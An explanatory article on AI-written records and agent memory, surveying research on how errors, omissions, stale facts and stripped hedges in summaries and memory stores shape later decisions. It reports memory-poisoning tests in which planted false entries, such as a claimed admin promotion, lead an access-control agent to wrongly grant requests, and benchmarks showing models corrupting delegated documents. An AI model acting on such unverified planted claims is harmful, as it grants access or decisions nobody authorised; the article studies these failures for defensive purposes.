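# AI-written records as lasting memory: how errors and slants in them shape later decisions

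## What are AI-written records, and why do organisations and agents rely on them?

An AI-written record is a text that an AI system wrote or rewrote and that somebody keeps for later use, such as a meeting note, summary, support ticket, wiki page or report. Organisations have long kept such texts, but software now drafts many of them and increasingly also reads them and acts on them.

In an invented but ordinary case, five people at a software firm meet in March to discuss the company that processes their card payments. One engineer complains about refunds that failed during a bad week in February. An AI system records the call, writes a half-page summary with the line "Refunds through the current provider are unreliable", and files it in the firm's wiki. In August a manager and a second AI system rely on that summary, though neither attended the meeting or opened the recording. The manager,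 who joined in June, has to decide whether to renew the provider's contract and lets it lapse. That same week the second AI system, assigned to add a refund button to the firm's app, finds the same line and writes code that sends every refund to the finance team for manual handling.

Firms can already buy tools for every step of this process. Loom, a video tool from the software company Atlassian, records a meeting and puts a summary with decisions and assigned tasks into Confluence, the company's wiki. Staff can turn those tasks into tickets in Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, and ask a separate AI agent about meetings they missed. A newer beta feature converts documents and meeting summaries into Jira tickets automatically. Notion's *AI Meeting Notes can now trigger Custom Agents* (2026) describes agents that update the project tracker, post a recap or file tickets for the engineers as soon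 as a meeting note is ready.

### Why a language model needs stored text

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The computation depends on the model's parameters, a very large number of values that developers set by training the model on huge amounts of text. Ordinary use does not change these values. The output otherwise depends only on some randomness in the choice of tokens and on the text the model receives at that moment, which can include instructions, the question, earlier turns of the conversation, and documents. Engineers call this text the context, and the most a model can take in at once is its context window.

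Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model picks an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, and software carries it out. The result is added to the context, and the model picks the next action. The context is lost when the session ends. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". If a coding agent spends Monday finding out why a test fails, it won't have the explanation in a new session on Tuesday unless something puts it back into the context.

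Models recall details less accurately as their context window fills, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot, and this limits the benefit of larger windows. Developers therefore shorten what the model has to read. When a conversation nears the limit, the model summarises it and continues in a new window that opens with the summary. A lead agent may also have a helper agent read tens of thousands of tokens and return a digest of one or two thousand. So even within a single long job, an agent works from model-written summaries.

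People often use the word "memory" for both a model's parameters and its stored text, but the two behave differently. Anyone with access can delete a sentence from a text file, and the change takes effect the next time an agent reads the file. Changing what a model absorbed in training generally takes more training, so for an agent in ordinary use, persistent state (whatever outlasts a session and can affect later ones) means stored text. Stored text also outlives the model. Wen and Ku (2026) count this as an advantage in *Knowledge Compounding* because a successor model can use plain text files as they stand, but it can also take over any mistakes in them.

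Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a simple example of this arrangement. According to Anthropic's documentation, it reads two kinds of file at the start of every conversation. People usually write the first kind, CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions. The agent writes the second kind, which holds notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, deadlines and decisions, and where to find things. The agent automatically loads an index of these notes into its context, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and opens the detailed files when it needs them.

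### Writing, storing, retrieving, acting

AI-written records work in a cycle. An agent writes up a meeting, or a model condenses a week of conversations and logs into a few short statements (consolidation). The text goes into a wiki, a ticket system or a memory store, which is the files or database where an agent keeps text for later sessions. Later, a reader finds it through a search or a link, or software loads it automatically. The reader acts on it, and the action usually produces something else to write down.

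Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of agents' errors, put the cycle into equations for a single agent. Let $m_t$ be the contents of the agent's external memory at step $t$, $a_t$ the action it takes, and $o_{t+1}$ what it then observes. The memory becomes

$$m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1}),$$

where $L_M$ is whatever procedure does the writing. A second equation covers the agent's belief state, its working picture of the situation. The agent revises its old belief in the light of the updated memory, the action it has just taken, the feedback on that action and what it then observed.

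The agent then bases its next plan on that belief and its goal. A sentence in memory can therefore affect every later plan for as long as it stays there, and no term in the equations depends on whether the sentence is true. The survey's loop runs within one task, but stored text extends it over months and across readers who have never been in contact with each other.

Some of those readers are people, like the manager in August, and another is the same agent in a later session. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes an agent that worked for several days on a program for modelling the afterglow of the Big Bang. It kept a progress file as its "portable long-term memory", with entries on what it had finished and what had failed. One sample entry records that an equation solver was unsuitable for the problem and names its replacement. Mishra-Sharma warns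 that without such entries, later sessions will repeat failed approaches.

Other agents also read the records. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes a product, in beta since August 2026, that gives all of a team's agents access to the same chat history, code and documents. Kerner points out that a wrong entry therefore harms the whole team.

### Karpathy's LLM Wiki

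*LLM Wiki*, a short note by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, describes a design for such records that many developers have since built on. Karpathy published it on 4 April 2026 for users to paste into their own agent. In this design, the model reads a folder of raw sources, which holds articles, papers, data or transcripts. It never alters them, so someone can in principle use them to rebuild a faulty wiki page. The model writes all of the wiki itself, a folder of linked pages in Markdown, a plain-text format. These pages include summaries of sources, pages on people and concepts, comparisons and an overview. A rules file, which Karpathy calls the schema, sets out how to lay out pages and what to do when a new source arrives.

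Three operations keep the wiki going:

- **Ingest.** The user adds a source. The model reads it, writes a summary page, revises the pages it bears on and adds a line to a running log. One source may touch 10 to 15 pages, and each of those edits is a chance for error.
- **Query.** The user asks a question. The model looks through an index of one-line descriptions, opens the pages that seem relevant and answers with citations. Iusztin (2026), in *Build an LLM Wiki from First Principles*, teaches the same routine, which spares the agent from loading the whole collection.
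- **Lint.** From time to time the model checks the wiki for contradictions, outdated claims, missing links and pages that nothing links to. Programmers use the word for automatic checks on code.

Karpathy also advises filing good answers back into the wiki as new pages, so that a useful comparison is not lost in the chat history. The wiki then grows from use as well as from reading sources. A later answer may therefore rest on an earlier answer, which puts it one step further from the source.

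Karpathy leaves open how closely a person watches all this. He prefers to ingest one source at a time and check the updates, but allows for large batches with less supervision. For a company wiki that takes in Slack threads, meeting transcripts and customer calls, his note mentions human review only as a possibility.

The usual alternative is to search the original sources afresh for each question. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with each question, then gives the model the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model answers, but nothing it worked out is saved for later questions. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of where this falls short, a question about which of two films has the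 older director. A search finds the pages about the films but can miss the biographies that contain the directors' birth dates, because their wording has little in common with the question. An agent with linked pages can follow the links from each film to its director and find the birth date there.

### What the records are good for

Compiled pages do seem to help on questions like that one. Ming and colleagues at Tencent tested their own version of the wiki on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. It scored 0.739 on F1, which measures how far an answer's words overlap with the correct answer's, against 0.659 for the best competing system. On the easier HotpotQA, the scores were closer, at 0.839 and 0.819. Their agent could make more tool calls than the competing systems, so some of the gain may come from extra searching.

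Wright (2026), in *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes*, found a similar pattern using materials from a university course. The wiki and RAG did about equally well on questions about single facts. On questions that linked several parts of the course, a language model judge gave the wiki 9.93 out of 10 and RAG 8.14. The wiki had only 12 pages, and only 14 of the questions linked several parts of the course.

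Whether the wiki also saves work for the computer is less clear. Wen and Ku write the cost of the $i$-th question as

$$C_i = (1 - H_i)\,C_{\text{generate}} + H_i\,C_{\text{retrieve}} + C_{\text{writeback}},$$

where $H_i$ is the share of the needed information that the wiki already holds, and the last term is the cost of writing the new page. As the wiki fills up, $H_i$ rises and questions should get cheaper. In their test of four questions, RAG used 13,600 tokens, the wiki 47,000, and loading the documents in full each time 305,000. The wiki run left behind one new page and five stored facts, and Wen and Ku argue that its extra tokens are better seen as an investment.

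Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, is more critical of the idea. Cochran fixed the predictions and scoring rules before putting 13 questions about 24 research papers to both systems, although the wiki's run began 77 minutes before the formal registration went through. The wiki was much better at connecting papers, but it used about 21 times as many tokens per question as RAG and cost far more to build, so it could never recover that cost. A more elaborate form of RAG closed roughly nine tenths of the quality gap on questions that called for synthesis, using fewer tokens than the wiki. Cochran also cites a study by Zhang that found the opposite on cost, but Zhang's system gave the model selected pages, whereas Cochran's agent browsed for up to 30 turns. Whether a wiki saves money probably depends on how the model reads it.

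The stronger argument is that AI saves people the work of maintaining records. Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value. Someone has to fix the links, update the summaries and notice when a new document contradicts an old page, and on most teams nobody wants the job. A model can revise 15 files in one pass. Figures for the time saved are scarce and tend to come from sellers. Atlassian, for example, quotes a customer who estimates the saving at 10 to 15 hours a week.

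Continuity is another reason to keep these records. *How our shape of collaboration is evolving with LLMs* (xCO and Gurden, 2026) explains that Dark Matter Labs adopted Karpathy's design because the organisation's most valuable insights were held by people and in message threads, and when someone left, their knowledge was usually lost. In *Beyond Memory*, Saboia Moreira and Sweet (2026) describe a template they built at the University of Notre Dame, in which people and several makes of agent share one wiki and by convention nobody deletes a page. Their priority is to keep a record of failures, which publications tend to leave out. In one project, two experiments were each reported to have answered 20 out of 20 questions. An audit cut the figures to 14 and 12, and a repair brought both up to 18. The project's records preserve the whole sequence, so a newcomer can see what went wrong as well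 as the final score.

Doing without records also causes problems, because an agent with no notes will often guess. In a June 2026 survey that Kerner cites, 57% of enterprises had traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent context.

### When a text becomes institutional memory

A text becomes institutional memory when later readers use it in place of the evidence behind it. Its age matters little. Even a week-old summary of a recording is institutional memory if people and agents read it instead of playing the recording. If everyone who opens the summary goes on to play the recording, the summary is only a finding aid.

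Lack of time pushes readers to rely on records instead of checking the sources. xCO and Gurden write that at Dark Matter Labs, summaries, notes and reports now arrive faster than anyone can read them, and people who cannot keep up with the summaries are unlikely to check the transcripts. Sometimes the record also outlasts its source. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, which, according to Anthropic, remain until the user or the agent edits or deletes them.

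The substitution can also affect tests. Wright reports that 100% of the wiki's answers to the linking questions were "grounded", against 64% for RAG. An answer counted as grounded if every claim in it traced back to the material the model had read, which for the wiki meant the wiki's own pages. An answer that repeated a page's misstatement of a lecture would therefore have counted as grounded, though Wright's separate correctness score could have revealed the error.

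*MemDoctor* (2026) tested what happens when such a page is wrong by planting false values in an agent's memory store during long dialogues, then asking questions that depended on them. The agent failed on 45% of these questions, compared with 2% without the planted errors, and 97% of its wrong answers cited the false entry as evidence. Four in five false values were still in the store when the dialogue ended. The harm an error did depended on whether the agent could find the right information elsewhere.

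## How do errors enter when an AI writes or edits a record?

In that test, researchers put the false values into the memory store on purpose. In ordinary use nobody has to, because a model can get things wrong when it first writes a record and again each time it edits one. The errors fall into roughly five kinds, which the invented meeting about refunds can illustrate:

- Invention: the model adds something that has no basis in its source. The summary states that the team agreed to look for another provider, although nobody suggested it.
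- Omission: the model leaves out something that a reader needs. The summary mentions the failed refunds but not that they all fell in one week of February.
- Distortion: the model keeps a point but changes its content. The engineer mentions 14 failed refunds and the summary has 40.
- Failure to replace an outdated statement: the provider fixes the fault in April and an agent files a note about it, but the old page still calls refunds unreliable.
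- Damage to passages the edit should have left alone: someone asks an agent to update the provider's phone number, and while rewriting the page it also changes the transaction fee from 1.4% to 1.9%.

These kinds of error can overlap. "Refunds through the current provider are unreliable" turns a complaint about February into a general claim by leaving out the bad week. Dropping a hedge such as "probably" also counts as distortion. But the kinds differ in how a reader could catch them. Anyone who plays the recording can spot an invention or a distortion, whereas an outdated statement may match its source exactly.

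### Writing from a source

Models are particularly at risk of inventing details when they have little to work from. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which AI-written diary entries were checked against the documented life of their subject. For each of 60 days, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 received a prompt with some sample entries and a single quotation for that day. Both models' entries failed the check on all 60 days. Their failure rate did not differ significantly from that of the original entries, which an older system wrote in 2025.

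The task more or less required the models to invent details, since one quotation doesn't show what somebody did that day. The 100% figure therefore can't be used to estimate error rates in meeting notes. Still, both models invented details instead of leaving them out. A note-taking agent faces a milder version of the same problem when its template has a "Decisions" field and the attendees made none.

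Models seem to make different errors when they have a full transcript. *EvoWiki* (Chen, Wang and Que, 2026) describes a wiki that a model builds from a series of meetings. The model takes the meetings in order and writes short statements about a project's decisions, risks and responsibilities, each linked to the passage it came from. When a new statement conflicts with an old one, the system labels the old one as overturned and keeps it for the history. A model then answers questions using only the wiki.

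Because writing and reading are separate steps, Chen and colleagues could trace each wrong answer to one or the other. Of 212 errors, 115 arose in writing and 97 in reading. The writing errors were about 58 omissions, 32 failures to replace an outdated statement and 25 distortions. The reading errors included about 28 cases where the model picked an outdated statement, 27 where it gave an incomplete answer and 18 where it made something up.

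Those three kinds account for all 115 writing errors, so none of them involved invented facts. Omissions were more than twice as common as distortions, and they are hard to catch because nothing on a wiki page shows that a fact is missing. The reading errors matter for records too, because a wiki like Karpathy's saves answers as new pages.

The breakdown is a limited guide to how often records are wrong. It gives only shares of errors, and the test could detect an error in the wiki only if a question depended on it. Claude Opus 4.5 also made up 1,000 of the meetings, 500 in English and 500 in Chinese. Real speech is messier, and Chen and colleagues say the wiki is likely to miss things when talk is informal or speech recognition adds noise.

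### Keeping a record up to date

One of their examples shows how a statement can go out of date without anyone making a mistake. The team on a project called Nexus Analytics first named a delayed security certification as its main launch risk. In the fourth meeting, the team changed this to a shortage of support staff, with two people to cover three large customers. In the fifth, they changed it again, to the risk that negotiations with the third customer would run past the end of the year. When asked for the main risk at the delivery stage, a model that had read all the transcripts gave the staff shortage, and a standard search system gave the certification delay. Both answers had once been correct, and someone checking the transcripts could have found a passage to support each one.

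EvoWiki answered this question correctly, apparently because it tracks which statement is current. When Chen and colleagues switched that feature off, leaving old and new statements together with nothing to tell them apart, its average accuracy over six sets of questions fell from 60.1% to 51.5%. Accuracy was also lower for facts that had changed more often. The standard search system scored 64.6% on questions about facts that had changed once or not at all, but only 42.8% where the facts had changed four times. EvoWiki's score fell less, from 71.0% to 66.9%.

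Outdated statements can also remain in a document after someone corrects it. In *EditPropBench*, Kruthof (2026) gave models artificial research papers and told them to change one fact in each. In one paper, the size of a dataset changes from 215 documents to 80. The paper also calls the dataset "medium-scale" and "neither tiny nor sprawling", and mentions "a few hundred items", so those phrases have to change too.

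The models nearly always fixed the sentences that repeated the number, but they did worse on the 461 cases in which the wording only implied it. The best system, a Claude Opus model, fixed 70.5% of these, and the weakest fixed 14.8%. The Opus model's rate fell to 55.5% when it wrote a plan before editing. Kruthof also used an AI classifier to look for such wording in 199 recent papers on language datasets and benchmarks, and found it in 74. A half-updated page is arguably more misleading than an untouched one, because the new number makes it look as if somebody has gone over the text.

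Agents also make unnecessary edits, each of which can introduce an error into correct text. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests agents that maintain software documentation, found that they missed changes users needed to know about and documented changes no user would notice. They typically made the second mistake when an internal part of the program had a name that sounded like a feature. Once an agent expected to make an edit, it tended to look for somewhere to make one.

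### DELEGATE-52

Most of the evidence on that last kind of damage comes from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that Microsoft researchers published in April 2026. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests what happens to a document when a person repeatedly hands it to a model without checking the results. Such a test normally needs a correct answer for every edit, so experts would have to write thousands of answers. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using reversible edits.

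One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it receives an instruction to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error. If $s$ is the original document, $M$ the model, and $x^{\rightarrow}$ and $x^{\leftarrow}$ the instructions to make and undo the edit, one round trip is

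$$t = M(s;\, x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t;\, x^{\leftarrow}).$$

The next round trip starts from $\hat{s}$, with whatever errors it now contains, and usually uses a different edit. Ten round trips make 20 interactions. The score after $k$ interactions is

$$\mathrm{RS@}k = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

where $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the document after $k/2$ round trips and sim is a measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1.

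Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program to score the similarity of documents in each of 52 domains, which range from Python code and accounting to recipes, fiction and music notation. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. The documents are real, come from the web and are mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Each comes with five to ten edits and a set of related files that the edits don't require.

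All 19 models damaged the content. By the end, the three best had lost about 25% of it on average, and the average loss across all the models was about 50%. The table gives the scores of six models, in per cent, and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a drop of 10+ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
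| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

Those sudden drops account for at least 80% of the total loss in every model. A typical document therefore comes through several edits almost unharmed and then loses a large piece in a single edit. Anyone who stops checking after the first few clean edits may miss that loss.

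"Lost" is also slightly misleading, because much of the content is still there but wrong. Laban and colleagues separated deletion from corruption by counting elements such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after. If a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine and scores 0.7, the missing ingredient accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for the remaining 0.2. By this measure, deletion accounted for 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models but only 22–27% for the two Claude models. Somebody may notice that a file has shrunk, but a ledger with the right number of entries and some wrong amounts looks fine until somebody checks the figures.

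Python was the only domain in which most models kept at least 98% of their files, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. Seventeen of the 19 models reached that level in Python, but even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on natural prose. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering files and 89.9% on everyday documents. Notes and wiki pages are mostly prose, so the Python result gives little reason to expect models to edit them as reliably.

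### How the damage builds up

The scores make it possible to check whether each round trip does the same harm. Claude 4.6 Opus had 94.2% left after the first. Had every later trip preserved the same share of what remained, the score after ten would have been

$$0.942^{10} \approx 0.55,$$

or 55%. It was in fact 73.1%, so the later trips did less damage. The first five cost 26.9 − 6.4 = 20.5 points and the last five only 6.4.

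Repeated edits may partly explain why the losses shrink after roughly the fifth round trip. Each document had only five to ten edits, so that is the earliest point at which the simulation had to start reusing them. In a separate test, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat a single edit ten times, and it finished at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. They suspect that ten different edits for every document would have produced heavier losses than they report.

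An average also flattens out when some documents are more fragile than others. Suppose that half of them never lose anything and the other half lose 11.6% on each trip. The first trip again leaves 94.2% on average, but after ten the average is about 65%, because half the documents are still intact. The fragile ones keep losing 11.6% per trip even as the average decline slows. The real runs look a little like this, since about half of the Claude 4.6 Opus runs never had a drop of 10 points. The losses also continued in longer runs, with GPT-5.4 falling to 58.7% in runs of 100 interactions.

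Scores were lower on longer documents. In a smaller test with five domains, GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Irrelevant files also lowered scores, and removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Both effects were small at first. After two interactions, the irrelevant files had lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points. Each extra 1,000 tokens of document lowered it by about 0.7 points at that stage and by 3.6 points by the end. A firm that tests an agent on one or two edits would probably underestimate both effects.

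Four GPT models' final scores were about six points lower on average when Laban and colleagues let them read files, write files and run code. For GPT-5.4, the difference was about three points. With tools, the models read two to five times as much text, which may have hurt their accuracy, and they still often wrote out whole files themselves.

### Objections and newer models

The tool result drew the sharpest criticism. On Hacker News, in the thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that reading a file and writing it back is much the same as retyping it. Modern coding agents have commands that replace one string or insert a line without touching the rest of the file. The models in the test could have made such changes by running code, and GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits. But Willison has a point about ordinary upkeep, because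 an agent that replaces only the phone number can't change the transaction fee further down the page.

Targeted replacement, however, leaves everything outside the edit unchanged, including sentences that the edit has just made false. For example, an agent that changes 215 to 80 and nothing else leaves the description "neither tiny nor sprawling" in place. Targeted replacement also doesn't help much when the job is to reorganise a whole page or condense a month of notes, because the model then has to rewrite most of the text.

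The edits are also artificial. People don't normally split a ledger and rejoin it ten times in a row, and most wiki changes add a paragraph or alter a line. DELEGATE-52 excludes edits that only add text because undoing them would be trivial. The 25% figure therefore doesn't measure how quickly wiki pages degrade. Consolidating records resembles the tested edits more closely, but it is meant to discard detail, so it can't be reversed to recover the original.

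The method favours the models in some ways. A model that does only part of an edit has less to undo, and an AI judge that reviewed about 12,400 steps found partial work in roughly one in six. The models rarely refused the task outright, so the low scores mostly reflect failed attempts. Automatic scoring can also penalise correct work. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which tests edits to office documents, reports that its checker rejected a correct figure because the reference answer was rounded.

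Microsoft's researchers replied to the discussion in May 2026 with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They call the benchmark a stress test and their tool setup simplified, and write that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. That seems likely, but the post has no measurements of how much these help.

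Tests with full agents suggest that many errors remain even with better tools. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) had coding agents format real Word files. Even when every change was spelled out, the best agent, Claude Code with Claude 4.6 Opus, got all the required changes right in only 62.9% of tasks. People working in Word managed 50.0% under the same strict scoring, so the task is difficult for people too. The test also concerns formatting, where a mistake does less harm than a wrong figure. *DocOps* (2026) tested several combinations of models and agent software on 210 document tasks. Performance fell substantially on tasks that required the agent to keep track of many steps or preserve a document's structure.

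The DELEGATE-52 scores all come from models released by March 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from late 2026. Newer models would very probably do better, since OpenAI's scores on the benchmark rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. The closest recent evidence is a benchmark in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* set that tests how well code holds up as agents keep extending it. On its strictest measure, GPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed only about 14–16% of the checkpoints. But building on their own code is a different skill from editing a page while leaving its other sentences intact.

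## How does a tentative remark become a stated fact?

A model can also make a record misleading by leaving out details, even if it invents nothing and gets every number right. Suppose the engineer in the invented meeting about refunds said, "I think the provider was dropping refunds last week, at least the big ones," and a model condensed this to "The provider drops refunds." The summary omits the speaker, hedge, date and condition, so a later reader can't tell that the claim began as one person's guess about large refunds in a single week.

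*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) uses the term "factwashing" for turning a tentative remark into a stated fact. Checks of factual accuracy tend to miss it because the claim appears in the source. Kwon gave Claude Haiku 4.5 44 stored notes, with the source text for each, and asked whether each note would mislead a later reader. The model missed 14 of the 20 notes that a human labeller had marked as misleading, often on the grounds that the note captured the core fact.

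### What each step can drop

Products such as mem0 and LangMem give agents a memory store. A model first picks out statements worth keeping and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. The rewrite can easily leave out who said it, because a transcript usually names the speaker at the start of a turn and not in each sentence.

Some systems then reduce the sentence to an entity, an attribute and a value, such as "Alice, clearance, admin". *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) points out that this format doesn't record reliability, so a guess is stored the same way as a confirmed fact.

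Hedges can also disappear when space is short. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had two Claude models compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. When a note gave its source and certainty in brackets after the claim, the doubt was still recognisable in 14.4% of one model's results and 40.8% of the other's. Putting the same information on labelled lines raised these figures to 30.3% and 56.1%. Making the bracketed text longer without adding information didn't help.

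In many of the other cases the claim disappeared, which may do less harm. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), an earlier paper by Kwon, found that a model with an empty memory tends to decline to answer. If the memory keeps a wrong conclusion but drops the work behind it, the model tends to repeat the conclusion confidently.

A summary can make a bad source look better without sounding more certain than the source. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small, older model summarise 74 Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges such as "maybe" became much rarer, but so did words that express certainty. A second model, given full transcripts, rated only 1 of the 64 misleading videos as sound, though it also rejected six of the ten sound ones. Given the summaries, it rated 32 of the 64 as sound.

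Relative dates cause problems whether or not the model converts them to calendar dates. When someone mentioned in passing a promotion "last Friday", mem0 stored "around June 19, 2026", which looks like an entry from a personnel system. LangMem stored "last week", which means little a month later.

When a model merges several notes into a general lesson, it tends to drop the conditions under which each note applied. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents grouped experiences that had little in common and then generalised from them. As they kept consolidating, some came to perform worse than the same agents with no memory.

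A flat statement can also keep an agent from finding out that the statement is wrong. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of a stored note that a software service failed. An agent that reads the note is less likely to try the service again, so it may never learn that the service now works.

### What an agent does with the stored claim

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) follows one remark to the decisions an agent bases on it. In an invented company, clearance rises from viewer to editor, admin and owner, and Alice is a viewer. A user mentions that Alice was promoted, and mem0 records as fact that her clearance is admin. In a later session, an access-control agent reads that record and decides whether to grant, deny or escalate each of Alice's requests.

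The agent applied the rules correctly to a false premise, granting every request up to admin level and denying only those that needed owner clearance.

To find out what the agent was responding to, Kwon bypassed the memory products and put the false claim directly into the prompt in seven wordings. Five models each decided 72 requests per wording. The table shows the percentage they wrongly granted. An agent that fully accepted the claim would wrongly grant 81% of these requests.

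| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, credited to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, falsely credited to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
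| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The named source made almost no difference, except that Haiku was more careful with a claim credited to a user. Hedges made a large difference on every model. In a second task, the agent approved expenses against an inflated budget figure. The three flat wordings gave the same result as before, but "probably" had less effect. Kwon also tested the reverse error, in which Alice was an admin but the memory described her as a viewer. The three models in that test denied every request that the false claim ruled out, so they weren't simply inclined to grant access.

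"Reportedly" was the main exception among the hedges. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like the flat statement, and Llama wrongly granted 68% of requests. Kwon examined the reasons that three of the models gave. GPT-4o mini's and Llama's reasons ignored the word. Sonnet granted 19 requests, even though its reasons mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of them. This weakness may be shrinking, since a stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests on average across three hearsay wordings, including "reportedly".

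This experiment gives good evidence about how those models treat flat and hedged claims. The evidence that memory products turn hedged claims into flat ones is weaker. Most of the remarks given to the products were casual, not hedged as Kwon describes them. For example, "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" contains no hedge for mem0 to remove.

With a simpler store that kept each remark word for word, Sonnet made no wrong grants. The other four models wrongly granted 72% of requests, the same share as with mem0's rewritten version. For these four, the rewriting made no difference unless Kwon also added a warning label.

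Kwon has tried a few remarks with real hedges, which make a better test. Zep, a product that stores facts as a network of links, never recorded "probably an admin" as a flat fact in 12 attempts, but it did so with 11 of 12 rumours. In *FACTWASH*, mem0 was given the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" and stored a promotion "around late July or early August 2026", leaving out that this was a rumour and adding a date that nobody had mentioned. Kwon's checking program flagged five of the eight notes that mem0 made from such remarks, although about one in four of its flags on real notes is a false alarm.

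### The case with no attacker

Someone who wants access could plant a remark like the one about Alice, but the same thing can happen when everyone is honest. Kwon wrote conversations in which somebody mentions early on that Alice is an admin before the talk moves to other subjects. Alice later becomes a viewer again. Somebody mentions this change before the session ends in half of the conversations, while in the rest the change happens elsewhere and word of it never reaches the memory product.

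When the same session included the correction, both products updated their notes, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. Without it, both kept the promotion as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

Those percentages are 11 and 12 out of 16, so the products differ by a single request. Each condition had only four conversations, and one model, Sonnet, made all the decisions. The case is also more about outdated information than lost hedges. The promotion had happened, and even a perfect note would have left out a change that nobody mentioned in the conversation. Kwon writes that the stored fact has no trace of its age, but mem0's note did include the approximate date of the promotion. That gave the agent a reason to question whether the note was still current, but it granted the requests anyway.

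### Labels, warnings and a second source

An obvious precaution is to mark the stored claim as unverified. In the tests with mem0, this label reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. In another version of the task, it cut Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18% but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen.

Kwon's explanation is that a label next to a confident sentence leaves the sentence as confident as before, so the model can ignore the label. Doubt works better when it is part of the claim, as in "Alice is probably an admin". This may be right, but it doesn't neatly fit other results in the study. Sentences such as "Alice is an admin, though this is unverified" also put the doubt after a flat claim, yet they kept wrong grants to 27% or less on average. The exact wording and the task seem to matter as well as the position of the doubt.

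Kwon also tried a stronger warning, telling the agent that the memory was unreliable and instructing it to escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero on all five models, but when Kwon repeated the test with a correct memory, every model escalated every request. The stored clearance was the agent's only information about Alice, so the instruction applied to every decision. The milder "unverified" label also caused unnecessary escalation, affecting between 0% and 74% of the requests that the models could have decided correctly.

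*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with seven newer models. A general warning that memory might be unreliable cut forbidden actions from 50.3% to 26.2%, but also cut permitted ones from 49.4% to 26.1%. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more success from telling an agent to treat all its notes as unverified. The share of runs in which the agent later relied on a user's doubtful claim fell from 36.3% to 27.8% on one agent framework and from 37.9% to 29.4% on another. The paper leaves open how much useful personalisation remains under such an instruction.

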